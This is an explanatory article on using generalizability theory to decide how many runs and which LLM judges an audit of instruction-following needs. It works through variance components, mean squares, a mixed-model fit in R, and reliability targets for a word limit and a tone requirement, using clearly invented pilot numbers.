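# Generalizability theory for LLM judge audits: how many runs and which judges each type of instruction needs

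## What an LLM judge audit measures and why its scores vary

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores the output of another AI system or marks it pass or fail. Auditors use LLM judges to check whether an application followed its instructions, mostly because people cannot read that much text. The same output can pass on one call and fail on the next, and two judges can disagree about it. Generalizability theory is a method from educational testing for finding the sources of this variation. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it in the 1960s for tests and ratings, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to LLM judges.

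Suppose an application turns a manager's notes on an employee into a short summary for a performance review. Its instructions include keeping the summary under 200 words and the tone constructive. The auditor collects a batch of summaries, sends each one to a judge model, and asks a yes-or-no question about each of these two requirements. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) asked LLM judges nearly the same two questions in a simulated human-resources audit. The requirements belong to different instruction types, because anyone can check a word limit by counting, while tone is a matter of interpretation on which two careful readers may disagree.

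A judge's verdicts can vary even when the summary stays the same. In an invented example, a summary has 197 words and includes the sentence "Dana's reports arrive late, and fixing that is the next step." The auditor sends it to the judge, and it passes both checks. The auditor sends it again with the same judge, prompt and settings, and it fails the tone check. Each independent call to the judge is a run. Runs differ because a language model samples its words with some randomness, and they can differ a little even at the setting meant to remove that randomness.

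A judge from another company might fail the tone on every run because it treats any mention of lateness as criticism. The original judge's verdict might also flip if the auditor rewords its prompt, say by opening with "You are a quality reviewer" or asking for the verdict in a different format. The rewording must not change the question, for example by also requiring a suggested next step. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on LLM ratings for applied linguists, treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument.

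The judge configuration is everything that determines how the judging works: the judge or panel of judges, the prompt, the scoring format and the decoding settings. Another run uses the same configuration, but using a different judge or rewording the prompt changes it.

These sources of variation can differ greatly in size. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance in its applications, most often the choice of judge. Temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, mattered much less, as did further repeats. That ordering may not hold for a word limit. An auditor who can afford five calls per summary still has to decide how to divide them, and running one judge five times measures different variation from running five judges once each.

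### One error term for everything

The older way to handle unsteady scores is classical test theory, which grew out of Charles Spearman's work on correlation in 1904. It rests on one equation:

observed score = true score + error

A person's true score is the average they would get over infinitely many repetitions of the test. Error is the difference between an observed score and the true score. A tester can't observe true scores but can estimate reliability, which is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. Reliability ranges from 0, when all the variance comes from error, to 1, when none does.

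For an LLM judge, the problem is the error term. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992), a teaching module by one of the theory's main developers, describes it as a "single, undifferentiated random error term". It combines the effects of an unlucky run, an unusual judge and an odd prompt wording. Suppose two auditors each score every summary twice, using a different judge the second time, and both get a reliability of 0.70 (again an invented number). In the first audit, each judge's scores vary from call to call, but the judges would agree if the auditor averaged enough runs. In the second, each judge gives the same score every time, but the judges disagree about which summaries are better. More runs would fix the first problem but would only add to the bill in the second audit, and the auditors can't tell from the 0.70 which problem they have.

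Testers knew about this problem and kept several reliability coefficients for different purposes. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), compares them. Test-retest reliability compares scores from the same test on two occasions, so the occasion counts as error but the choice of questions does not. Parallel-forms reliability uses a different test on each occasion, so both count as error. Internal consistency uses a single sitting, so effects peculiar to that sitting don't count as error. Parallel forms almost always gives the lowest figure and internal consistency the highest, so how reliable a test looks depends partly on the design the tester picks. An auditor who reruns one judge under one prompt and reports the agreement has basically done a test-retest study, in which the effects of that judge and that wording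 repeat on every run and are counted as signal.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that a reliability coefficient can reveal little about the judge. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short answers to science questions against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge got 4.72% of the points wrong. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a classical internal-consistency coefficient for yes-or-no items, and got 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have had almost the same coefficient.

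The near-tie is partly luck, as Zhu says. This judge's errors were clustered, and the same number of errors scattered at random would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47. The simulations are stronger evidence that the coefficient depends heavily on the material the judge scores. With the judge's error rate set at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed from one another moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu's data also contain only one judge and one prompt, so no coefficient computed from them can measure variation between judges.

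### Splitting the error up

Generalizability theory keeps the observed score and divides the error into parts. Brennan calls classical test theory and analysis of variance (the standard statistical technique for dividing variation among its sources) the parents of the theory, but says the analogy is imperfect because the theory also has its own conceptual framework. Much of that framework consists of decisions the investigator must make before looking at any coefficient.

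One of the auditor's decisions is what the scores should distinguish, called the object of measurement. In Brennan's running example, the objects are people who write essays. In the audit, they could be single summaries, if the auditor wants to catch bad ones before a manager sends them, or whole systems, if the auditor wants to know whether this month's version of the application follows its instructions better than last month's. Differences between summaries are the signal when the auditor is looking for bad ones, but they are mostly a nuisance when comparing versions, because the result then depends on which notes the auditor happened to include. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on how large an LLM-scored benchmark has to be, takes the system as its object and criticises earlier applications of the theory for taking the item, arguing that they answer a question about annotation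 quality when the benchmark's users have a different one.

A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the judge, the run or the wording of the prompt. The investigator decides which versions of each facet are acceptable. In Brennan's example, one investigator might accept only college instructors with a PhD in English as raters, while another is interested in high school teachers, so the results of one may be of little interest to the other. An auditor similarly decides whether to accept any capable model as a judge or only the one they have licensed. The judge is a random facet if the conclusion should hold for other judges of the same kind, and a fixed facet if the conclusion covers only the judges used.

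Fixing a facet makes the figures look better by narrowing the claim, without improving the measurements. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) gives a worked example in which the theory's counterpart to reliability rises from .74 to .88 when the essay questions are fixed, but the higher figure applies only to those questions.

The theory replaces the true score with a universe score, the average an object would get over all acceptable judges, wordings and runs. A universe score depends on someone's list of acceptable conditions, so it is harder than a true score to mistake for a plain fact about the summary. Adding a harsher family of judges to the list, for example, would change the same summary's universe score.

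With those choices made, the auditor runs a pilot called a G-study (G for generalizability). Several judges score the same sample of summaries, under several wordings and over several runs, and the auditor estimates how much of the variance comes from each source and each combination of sources. The combinations matter because a judge that interprets "constructive" differently from the others ranks the summaries in a different order. When the aim is to find the worst summaries, that is a much bigger problem than a judge being stricter with every summary, which shifts all the scores without changing their order.

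The pilot has to vary every factor whose effect the auditor wants to measure. If it uses only one judge, the auditor can't estimate how much judges differ, and any reliability calculated from the pilot is biased. NCME calls this "the problem of one".

The D-study (D for decision) needs no new scores. It uses the estimates from the pilot to project how reliable the average score would be with different numbers of judges, wordings or runs. In Brennan's example, the essay questions changed the order of the writers more than the raters did, with almost four times the variance. Adding questions therefore reduced the error faster than adding raters, and going beyond three raters reduced it very little further.

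*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, states the auditor's question well: "does a particular audit need more iterations, more models, or both?" But its reported variance estimates come from a simpler analysis that treats each pairing of model and prompt as a single unit. This isolates the variance due to repetition but leaves the effects of models and prompts mixed together, so the estimates cannot show whether an audit needs more models.

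### Where the theory came from

According to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), most researchers date generalizability theory to a 1972 book, though the work behind it is mostly from the 1960s and its origins could be traced to the 1920s. Between 1920 and 1955, Ronald Fisher, Cyril Burt and several others laid the groundwork by applying analysis of variance to test scores and examiners' marks. Cronbach came to the theory from his 1951 coefficient alpha, still the most familiar reliability figure in psychology. Alpha describes how consistent scores are across questions when the occasion is fixed. He had imagined five companion coefficients, each with a different combination of things varying, but never wrote them up. By the time the fuller theory existed, he and his colleagues had largely lost interest in coefficients. He was still reconsidering the 1951 paper half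 a century later, in *My current thoughts on coefficient alpha and successor procedures* (Cronbach and Shavelson, 2004).

According to Brennan, technical reports from 1960 and 1961 already contained most of the theory for a single kind of score. Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam turned them into three journal articles. The 1963 article by Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser was subtitled "A liberalization of reliability theory". Among other things, the new theory relaxed the classical assumption that interchangeable measurements have equal averages. This matters for LLM judges because some are more lenient than others. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, extended the theory to procedures that vary in two respects at once, such as an audit that changes both judges and prompt wordings.

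The 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, added Harinder Nanda as an author and became the defining treatment. By then the group had also worked out a multivariate version for objects with several universe scores each, such as a summary with one score for length and another for tone. Shavelson and Webb wrote a short introduction in 1991, and Brennan's 2001 book is the extended modern account that Kishore and the NCME slides both draw on. The method reached language models partly through essay marking. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to human and LLM raters of an Advanced Placement exam in Chinese.

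### Reliable and right

These methods measure how consistent a judge's scores are, not whether they are correct. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. Similarly, a judge that always counts fifteen words too few will pass a 210-word summary on every run, and repeating the call a hundred times will only make the auditor more confident in the mistake. A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Validity requires reliability, since scores that are mostly noise cannot measure much, but reliability is never enough. Averaging over more judges does not solve the problem, because judges can share a fault. Kishore points out that if every model and every prompt rewards longer answers, the extra variance counts as signal and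 the reliability figure goes up. An auditor can find such errors in word-limit scores with a few lines of code that count words, but finding them in tone scores requires people to label some of the summaries.

### What an auditor would want from it

An auditor can use D-studies to estimate how many runs each instruction type needs. Choosing which judge to use is harder, because when the judge is a random facet, the variance estimates describe a pool of judges rather than any one of them. For flagging individual models or prompts, Kishore recommends adding many-facet Rasch measurement, which estimates how severe each rater is. The auditor can still compare whole judge configurations by projecting the reliability of each, provided the pilot included the judges and wordings in question. Covering each instruction type adds work, because a judge's trouble with counting to 200 gives no obvious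 clue to how it will handle tone, so the auditor would need separate estimates for the two.

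## Designing the study and estimating the variance components

The auditor needs a pilot with several judges and repeated runs to get separate estimates for the word limit and for tone. All calculations from here on use an invented pilot, in which the auditor draws 50 summaries at random from ordinary use of the performance-review application. Each summary goes to four judge models, three times per judge. Each call covers only one instruction, so the word limit and tone each require 50 × 4 × 3 = 600 calls.

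The random draw matters because the variance between summaries depends on which summaries are in the pilot. If the auditor picked too many terrible ones, every judge would look more reliable than it will be on ordinary summaries.

The judges score how well the summary follows the instruction on a scale from 1 to 5. The theory treats scores as numbers with equal gaps between them, which Stanford AIMS Lab says is usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly evenly spaced categories. Pass-or-fail verdicts are harder to handle and are covered later.

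### Every judge scores every summary

The pilot crosses summaries with judges, meaning that every judge scores every summary. If each judge scored a separate batch instead, and one judge's scores were half a point lower than the rest, the auditor could not tell from the data whether that judge was strict or its batch was poor. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory: 1973–1980*, report that Cronbach and colleagues recommended crossed pilots in most cases because such pilots let the investigator estimate every variance component. Separate batches would cover 200 summaries for the same 600 calls, but the auditor could not measure disagreement between judges.

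Runs, by contrast, are nested within each pair of summary and judge. The run number is only a label, so the second run of one judge on summary 17 has nothing in common with the second run of another judge on summary 30. The usual notation for this design is r:(o × j), where o is the output, j the judge and r the run, and the colon means "within". Kishore uses the same layout for LLM ratings, with the wording of the prompt as a third crossed condition.

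The nesting makes sense only if the runs are interchangeable. If the auditor made all the first runs on Monday and all the third runs on Friday, after the provider had updated the model, the run number would indicate which version of the model gave the score. Shuffling the calls and finishing them quickly avoids most of this problem. Asking for three scores in one reply does not count as three runs, because the earlier scores are in the model's context when it produces the later ones.

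### Random or fixed judges

The auditor also has to decide whether the four judges represent a wider pool, but this decision doesn't change the pilot or the estimates. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, a tutorial by Huebner, Skar and Huang that uses real ratings of schoolchildren's writing, follows the standard practice of estimating the components as if every facet were random and distinguishing fixed facets from random ones afterwards.

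Disagreement among the judges about which summaries are better counts as error if the judges are random. If they are fixed, the universe score is the average over these four judges, so the variance due to disagreement, divided by the number of judges, counts as signal. In the invented tone data, fixing the judges would raise the signal from 0.40 to 0.40 + 0.20/4 = 0.45.

Researchers differ on whether to treat LLM judges as fixed or random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats them as fixed, on the grounds that people choose judge models deliberately and seldom want to generalize to a population of models. Kishore accepts either, as long as researchers state which claim they are making. For an audit, random is probably the safer choice. Providers update and retire models, so an auditor may be unable a year later to repeat a finding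 that holds only for four particular models. The calculations below treat judges as random.

Four models from a few companies are not a random sample, so the auditor should at least state which pool of models they represent. The nine judges in *Ask Which, Not How Good* included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, and leaving out the judges that nobody would use in practice changed how many judges its benchmarks needed. The nine also included the same model reached through two providers. Changing the provider produced only 1.4% to 5.0% as much disagreement as changing between different current models, so an auditor who reaches one model through two providers effectively has one judge.

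### A separate study for each instruction type

Instruction type is a fixed facet because the auditor isn't sampling instructions from a larger pool, as a random facet would require. Next month's audit will cover the same word limit and the same tone requirement, and the auditor wants an answer for each. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, treats the types of prompt in an essay test the same way. If every version of the test contains one narrative and one persuasive prompt, the types are fixed, even though the actual prompts change from version to version.

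Pooling the two types of instruction would also give numbers that describe neither. In the invented pilot, the variance between runs is 0.30 for the word limit and 0.05 for tone, and the variance due to disagreement between judges is 0.08 for the word limit and 0.20 for tone. The averages, 0.175 and 0.14, would make runs and judges look about equally important, which is wrong for both instructions.

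Something similar happened in ratings analysed by Huebner and colleagues, in which two raters scored 419 texts on eight scales, including organization, spelling and punctuation. A pooled analysis put the variance in rater strictness at 0.00, but analysing each scale separately gave 0.04 or less on seven scales and 0.21 on the eighth. (Their commentary describes the variance as close to zero on all eight, but their table lists 0.21, and the surrounding covariances are consistent with that figure.) The pooled analysis had averaged the difference over all the scales, so it appeared only as a rater-by-scale variance of 0.04. A variance estimated from two raters is very rough, but an auditor would still want to know that the raters might be applying different standards on one scale.

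The auditor therefore treats each instruction type as a fixed stratum, a category with its own G-study. If an instruction applies only to some outputs, as when a phrase is required only in summaries for staff on probation, its study uses just those outputs.

When the same summaries are scored on several types of instruction, the auditor can analyze the types together with multivariate generalizability theory, which keeps separate variance components for each type and adds covariances between types. A positive covariance between universe scores would mean that summaries that respect the word limit also tend to have a better tone. A positive covariance between judge effects would mean that judges that are lenient about length also tend to be lenient about tone. If one call returned both scores, an odd run could push both in the same direction, and the run errors would covary too. The invented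 pilot avoids this by asking about each instruction in a separate call.

Linking the studies does not change the answer for either type. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* used the multivariate version for seven LLM raters and two fixed types of writing task, and points out that separate analyses of the two types would give the same variance components. The covariances become necessary when the auditor combines the types into a single compliance score. Take equal weights and an invented covariance of 0.10 between the universe scores for length and tone. The universe-score variance of the combined score is then

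0.5² × 0.60 + 0.5² × 0.40 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30

and without the covariance the auditor would have got 0.25. The covariance also gives the correlation between the two universe scores, which is 0.10/√(0.60 × 0.40), or about 0.20. That is low enough to justify keeping two separate instructions. In the children's writing, by contrast, Huebner and colleagues estimated a correlation of 1.00 between two of the scales, so both scales put the writers in the same order.

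### Hidden facets

A hidden facet is a condition that the auditor wants to generalize over but that the pilot never varies. The obvious one here is the wording of the judge prompt. The invented pilot uses one wording for each instruction type, so any effect of the wording is present in every score.

Brennan works through the equivalent problem in essay tests, where several raters score many writers on a single essay prompt. The scores cannot separate how well people write from how well they write on that particular prompt, so the estimated variance between people is the sum of both. The same happens in the audit. Writing p for the prompt wording, the pilot's estimates contain the following:

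| Estimate from a pilot with one wording | What it really contains |
|---|---|
| Output | σ²ₒ + σ²ₒₚ |
| Judge | σ²ⱼ + σ²ⱼₚ |
| Output × judge | σ²ₒⱼ + σ²ₒⱼₚ |
| Run | σ²ₑ |

If the wording simply raises or lowers all the scores, the effect becomes part of the overall average and the pilot can't detect it. The σ²ₒₚ in the output row is a bigger problem. It is the variance that arises because some summaries score better under one wording and others under another. An auditor who wants the result to hold for any reasonable wording should count it as error, but the pilot includes it in the signal. If it made up 0.06 (another invented number) of the 0.40 for tone, the true signal would be 0.34.

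The effect can be very large. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, each student answered two emails, and LLM raters scored the replies. The reliability for a single rater and a single email was .651 when the researchers treated the email as fixed and .289 when they treated it as one of many possible emails. Both calculations used the same ratings, but the second counted as error the variance that arose because individual students did better on one email than on the other. That variance was 0.433, larger than the variance of 0.345 for overall differences between students. With one email per student, the researchers could have calculated only the higher reliability.

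More data of the same kind does not help. Brennan describes testing organizations that defend their scoring with many high correlations, each from a study that used a single prompt. Even if each study used a different prompt, the correlations are all too high for the same reason. The remedy is an additional study, which can be smaller than the main one but needs at least two prompts. For the audit, having each of the four judges score 20 summaries once under each of two wordings would take 160 calls and give at least a rough estimate of σ²ₒₚ.

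Researchers disagree about how much a rewording may alter without changing the question. Kishore varies the order of the score descriptions, the role given to the model and the reply format. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* keeps the answer format constant, and its analysis of a multiple-choice test supports that choice. The three variance terms involving the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance in the final estimate. A fifth wording, which the paper excluded, did not tell the model to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. An auditor who varies the format should check that the replies are still complete before interpreting the variance.

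The questions in a rubric can be a hidden facet too. A word limit needs only one question, but an auditor could check for a constructive tone by asking whether the summary avoids blame, mentions something the employee does well, or suggests a way to improve. These questions are nested within the instruction type, since none of them makes sense for a word limit. If the pilot asks only one of them, the auditor cannot tell whether a result is due to tone or to that question. Brennan calls the two "completely confounded", because choosing the question also determines the type. This is harmless if the client's specification lists the exact questions, because the questions are then fixed. If the auditor chose one question from many equally suitable ones, the pilot needs at least two.

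The invented pilot has one wording and one question for each type of instruction and treats both as fixed, so its results hold only for those wordings and questions.

### The model for one instruction type

With those choices made, each score is a sum of five parts:

X = μ + output + judge + output × judge + run

Here μ is the average over all summaries, judges and runs. Suppose a judge gives summary 17 a tone score of 4. The overall average is 3.9, and summary 17 is better than most, which adds 0.6. The judge is strict, which subtracts 0.3. It also scores summary 17 lower than its general strictness would predict, which subtracts another 0.4. On this run, the score was 0.2 higher than the judge's average for the summary, so the total is 3.9 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 4.0.

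The auditor never observes these parts separately and only needs to estimate how much they vary. Each part except μ, which is constant, has a variance component.

- **σ²ₒ, output:** how much the summaries differ in their universe scores. This is the signal, and if it is close to zero the auditor has nothing to detect.
- **σ²ⱼ, judge:** how much the judges differ in overall strictness. This does not change which summaries come out worst, but it matters if the auditor flags everything below a fixed score, because a strict judge will flag more.
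- **σ²ₒⱼ, output × judge:** how much the judges disagree about particular summaries after allowing for strictness. More runs do not reduce it.
- **σ²ₑ, run:** how much one judge's score for one summary changes from call to call.

The run component also includes variation from anything else that changed between calls without the auditor recording it, and it depends on the temperature. *Ask Which, Not How Good* kept the temperature constant for all its judges and notes that its repeated runs therefore measure variation only at that setting.

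### From mean squares to variance components

The traditional way to estimate the components is analysis of variance. It starts with mean squares, which are measures of spread the auditor calculates directly from the scores. Here the numbers of outputs, judges and runs are nₒ = 50, nⱼ = 4 and nᵣ = 3.

The mean square for runs is the simplest to calculate. For each pair of summary and judge, the auditor computes the variance of the three scores, then averages these variances over all 200 pairs. Only the run changes within a pair, so this average estimates σ²ₑ directly.

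For outputs, the auditor averages the 12 scores that each summary received, calculates the variance of the 50 averages, and multiplies it by 12. The averages vary because the summaries really differ, but disagreement and run noise also contribute, since averaging over four judges and three runs only shrinks them. The variance of the averages is expected to be

σ²ₒ + σ²ₒⱼ/4 + σ²ₑ/12

Differences in judge strictness don't add to the expected variance of the summary averages because the same four judges scored every summary. Multiplying that variance by 12, the number of scores per summary, gives the expected mean square for outputs, 12σ²ₒ + 3σ²ₒⱼ + σ²ₑ. The judge mean square is calculated the same way from the average of each judge's 150 scores. For the interaction, the auditor averages the scores for each pair of summary and judge, subtracts the value predicted from the summary's and judge's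 averages, and measures the spread of the remainders.

The table gives the expected mean squares with the values from the invented pilot. Each mean square's degrees of freedom are the number of independent deviations used to compute it.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square | Word limit (invented) | Tone (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 49 | σ²ₑ + nᵣσ²ₒⱼ + nⱼnᵣσ²ₒ | 7.74 | 5.45 |
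| Judge | 3 | σ²ₑ + nᵣσ²ₒⱼ + nₒnᵣσ²ⱼ | 3.54 | 15.65 |
| Output × judge | 147 | σ²ₑ + nᵣσ²ₒⱼ | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Run | 400 | σ²ₑ | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Each line contains everything in a simpler line plus one new term, so the auditor can work from the bottom up by subtraction. For the word limit:

- σ²ₑ = 0.30
- σ²ₒⱼ = (0.54 − 0.30)/3 = 0.08
- σ²ⱼ = (3.54 − 0.54)/(50 × 3) = 3.00/150 = 0.02
- σ²ₒ = (7.74 − 0.54)/(4 × 3) = 7.20/12 = 0.60

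The subtraction in the last line removes the part of the spread that isn't real. The variance of the 50 summary averages is 7.74/12, or 0.645, and 0.045 of that is leftover disagreement and run noise. The same steps for tone give the other column of results:

| Component | Word limit (invented) | Share | Tone (invented) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, σ²ₒ | 0.60 | 60% | 0.40 | 53% |
| Judge, σ²ⱼ | 0.02 | 2% | 0.10 | 13% |
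| Output × judge, σ²ₒⱼ | 0.08 | 8% | 0.20 | 27% |
| Run, σ²ₑ | 0.30 | 30% | 0.05 | 7% |
| Total | 1.00 | 100% | 0.75 | 100% |

The shares describe one score from one run of one judge. Taking the square roots of the variance components gives standard deviations in points on the 1-to-5 scale. When a judge rescores the same summary, its word-limit score has a standard deviation of about 0.55 points from run to run, perhaps because the model counts the words differently each time. For tone, the run-to-run standard deviation is only 0.22, but the judges differ more from one another. The standard deviation is about 0.32 points for their overall strictness and 0.45 for their disagreements about particular summaries. An auditor who reran only one judge would miss these differences, see nearly the same tone score every time, and might conclude that tone is the easier instruction to judge.

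The mean squares are easy to misread. The largest is 15.65, for judges on tone, compared with 5.45 for outputs. It is large mostly because its formula multiplies the judge component, σ²ⱼ, by 150. That component is a quarter of the size of the signal, and it is much less certain than the run component because it is estimated from only four judges.

### Why one run per pair is not enough

With only one run per judge, an auditor cannot separate run noise from disagreement between judges. Repeat runs are therefore needed, even though three runs cost three times as much as one and an auditor might prefer to spend the money on more summaries. Suppose one judge gives summary 17 a 4 and an equally strict judge gives it a 2. A one-run pilot would contain only those two scores. If a second run gives 4 and 2 again, the judges disagree about the summary, but if it gives 3 and 3, they may not disagree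 at all.

With only one run per output and judge, the table of mean squares loses its bottom row, because a single score has no spread. The output × judge row then estimates only the sum σ²ₑ + σ²ₒⱼ, which is about 0.38 for the word limit and 0.25 for tone. About four-fifths of the 0.38 is run noise, while four-fifths of the 0.25 is disagreement between judges. An auditor could still estimate σ²ₒ and σ²ⱼ by subtraction, but without that split would probably conclude that the word limit has the same problem as tone, only somewhat worse. Stanford AIMS Lab argues that the design comes before the choice of statistical model, because no model can separate two effects that never vary separately in the data.

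The combined figure is enough for an auditor who will call each judge only once per summary, because the two sources then always appear together. But choosing how many runs to make requires separate estimates.

A pilot can also record three runs when the judge ran only once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* planned three runs for each combination of system, question and judge, but the service relaying the calls stored replies and sent them again. The repeated replies were byte-identical in 99.8% of the combinations, and the estimated run variance was zero. In the invented word-limit data, the same fault would give an estimate of 0.00 for runs and about 0.38 for disagreement, so the auditor would look for better judges when the real problem was noise between runs. Identifiers logged for every reply revealed the error. An auditor who sees a run variance of exactly zero should check for stored replies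 before concluding that the judge is perfectly steady.

### Fitting a mixed model instead

Most researchers now let software do the estimation with a linear mixed model, which treats the output, judge and interaction effects as random draws and estimates the variance of each. The usual method is restricted maximum likelihood, or REML. It looks for the variances that make the observed scores most probable, with a correction for having estimated the average from the same data. In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the model for tone is:

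```r
fit <- lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | output) + (1 | judge) + (1 | output:judge),
            data = subset(pilot, type == "tone"), REML = TRUE)
```

The data need one row per call, with columns for the output, the judge, the instruction type and the score. The first 1 stands for the overall average, and each term in brackets adds one variance component. The run component has no term because it is the residual, the variance the other terms leave unexplained. The interaction term is easy to forget, but without it the disagreement between judges is counted in the residual, and the run variance for tone comes out at about 0.21 instead of 0.05.

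When every judge has scored every summary the same number of times, REML and the subtraction method agree as long as no estimate is negative. Kishore compared them on simulated ratings, and the estimates matched to three decimals. The subtraction method still has some use because it is quick. *Ask Which, Not How Good* used it instead of REML because the estimation had to be repeated for many sets of judges and hundreds of simulated data sets.

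### Missing scores

Judges sometimes return an empty reply or one without a usable score. The multipliers in the expected mean squares assume three runs in every pair, so the simple subtraction no longer works when some are missing. Smith and Kline (2025) warn in their tutorial, *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses*, that such data are not straightforward to analyse. REML handles missing runs much better. When Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random, no component changed by more than .001.

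That test is only partly reassuring, because real failures are rarely random. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, some judge models that reason before answering returned nothing because the limit on reply length left room for a score but not for the reasoning. This silently removed a judge from the panel. Elsewhere in the study, longer prompts caused so many empty replies from one judge that the analysis had to drop it, along with 12 of the 50 questions. If a judge in the audit failed mostly on long summaries, the remaining word-limit scores would come mostly from the easy cases, and REML could not recover the missing scores for the difficult ones. The auditor should count the missing scores by judge and by summary length before fitting anything. If one judge accounts for most of them, it is better to fix the setting and rerun that judge.

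### Negative estimates

Estimating a variance by subtraction can give a negative number, even though a true variance is never negative. If the output × judge mean square for the word limit had been 0.27 instead of 0.54, the estimate of σ²ₒⱼ would have been (0.27 − 0.30)/3 = −0.01. A negative estimate usually means that the true value is close to zero and the subtracted mean square happened to be the larger of the two by chance.

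Cronbach and colleagues, quoted by Shavelson and Webb, suggested replacing the negative estimate with zero and using that zero in the calculations for the lines above. In the example, this gives σ²ₒ = (7.74 − 0.30)/12 = 0.620, compared with 0.6225 from plain subtraction. The difference is trivial here, but the practice slightly biases the estimates because it corrects errors in one direction only. *Ask Which, Not How Good* replaces negative values with zero when it reports shares of variance but keeps them when it calculates measurement error, so that the replacement can't make the benchmark look more or less precise. In lme4, REML estimates can't go below zero. When one stops at zero, lme4 prints a "singular fit" message, which in a pilot like this one often means only that the component is too small to detect.

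A clearly negative estimate in a large pilot is more worrying, because it can mean that the statistical model is wrong. This could happen if the auditor had asked for all three scores in one reply. A judge asked to score the same summary three times in one reply may make the scores differ, giving a 3, a 4 and a 5 where three independent calls would each have returned a 4. The scores within each pair would then vary widely while the pair averages hardly changed, and the subtraction would give a negative result. Setting the estimate to zero would hide the mistake. The auditor would have to collect the runs again as separate calls.

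## Calculating how many runs and judges are needed

The D-study uses simple arithmetic on the pilot's variance components for each instruction type. From here on, nⱼ and nᵣ are the numbers of judges and runs per judge that the auditor is considering, rather than the pilot's four and three. The projections treat the pilot's estimates as exact, which overstates the precision of any estimate based on only four judges.

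### Relative and absolute error

Suppose each judge scores a summary nᵣ times and the auditor averages all the scores. Averaging shrinks each source of error according to how many independent draws of it the average contains. Five runs of one judge contain five draws of run noise but only one judge's opinion of the summary. Three judges with five runs each contain fifteen draws of run noise and three opinions. The relative error variance is therefore

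σ²(δ) = σ²ₒⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₑ/(nⱼnᵣ)

This is the error that can change the order of the summaries, so it leaves out judge strictness. The absolute error variance adds strictness, for audits that compare each average with a cut-off:

σ²(Δ) = σ²ⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₒⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₑ/(nⱼnᵣ)

Each kind of error has its own coefficient:

Eρ² = σ²ₒ/(σ²ₒ + σ²(δ))

Φ = σ²ₒ/(σ²ₒ + σ²(Δ))

An auditor who wants to send the ten worst summaries to a human reviewer needs the generalizability coefficient, Eρ², but an auditor who flags every summary that averages below 3 needs the dependability coefficient, Φ, which is never higher than Eρ². NCME describes Eρ² as the expected squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores, so an Eρ² of 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89.

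For a single call to a single judge, the invented pilot gives

- **word limit:** Eρ² = 0.60/(0.60 + 0.08 + 0.30) = 0.61
- **tone:** Eρ² = 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.62

An auditor who saw only these two figures would assume that the two instructions need the same remedy.

### Solving for the number of runs

Let c be the reliability the auditor wants. Rearranging the formula for Eρ² shows that the error variance can be at most σ²ₒ(1 − c)/c. For a target of 0.80 that is a quarter of the signal, or 0.15 for the word limit and 0.10 for tone. Disagreement between judges takes up σ²ₒⱼ/nⱼ of this allowance however often each judge runs, and the run noise has to fit into what is left. So the auditor needs

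nᵣ ≥ σ²ₑ / (nⱼ × [σ²ₒ(1 − c)/c − σ²ₒⱼ/nⱼ])

rounded up to a whole number. If the bracket is zero or negative, disagreement alone has used up the allowance and no number of runs is enough.

With one judge on the word limit, the bracket is 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07, and 0.30/0.07 is about 4.3, so the auditor needs five runs, which give an Eρ² of 0.81. With one judge on tone, the bracket is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, so no number of runs with that judge can reach the target. Adding a second judge raises the bracket to zero, and the target is still out of reach however many runs each judge does. With three judges the bracket is about 0.033, and one run each gives an Eρ² of 0.83.

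The single-judge ceiling comes from the same algebra. As the number of runs grows, σ²ₑ/nᵣ shrinks towards zero, and for one judge this leaves

σ²ₒ/(σ²ₒ + σ²ₒⱼ)

The ceiling is 0.60/0.68 = 0.88 for the word limit and 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 for tone. *Ask Which, Not How Good* derives the corresponding ceiling for benchmarks that compare whole systems, where adding questions cannot remove judges' disagreement about which systems are better. The paper describes the derivation as standard and says that nobody had worked out what it implies for LLM-judged benchmarks.

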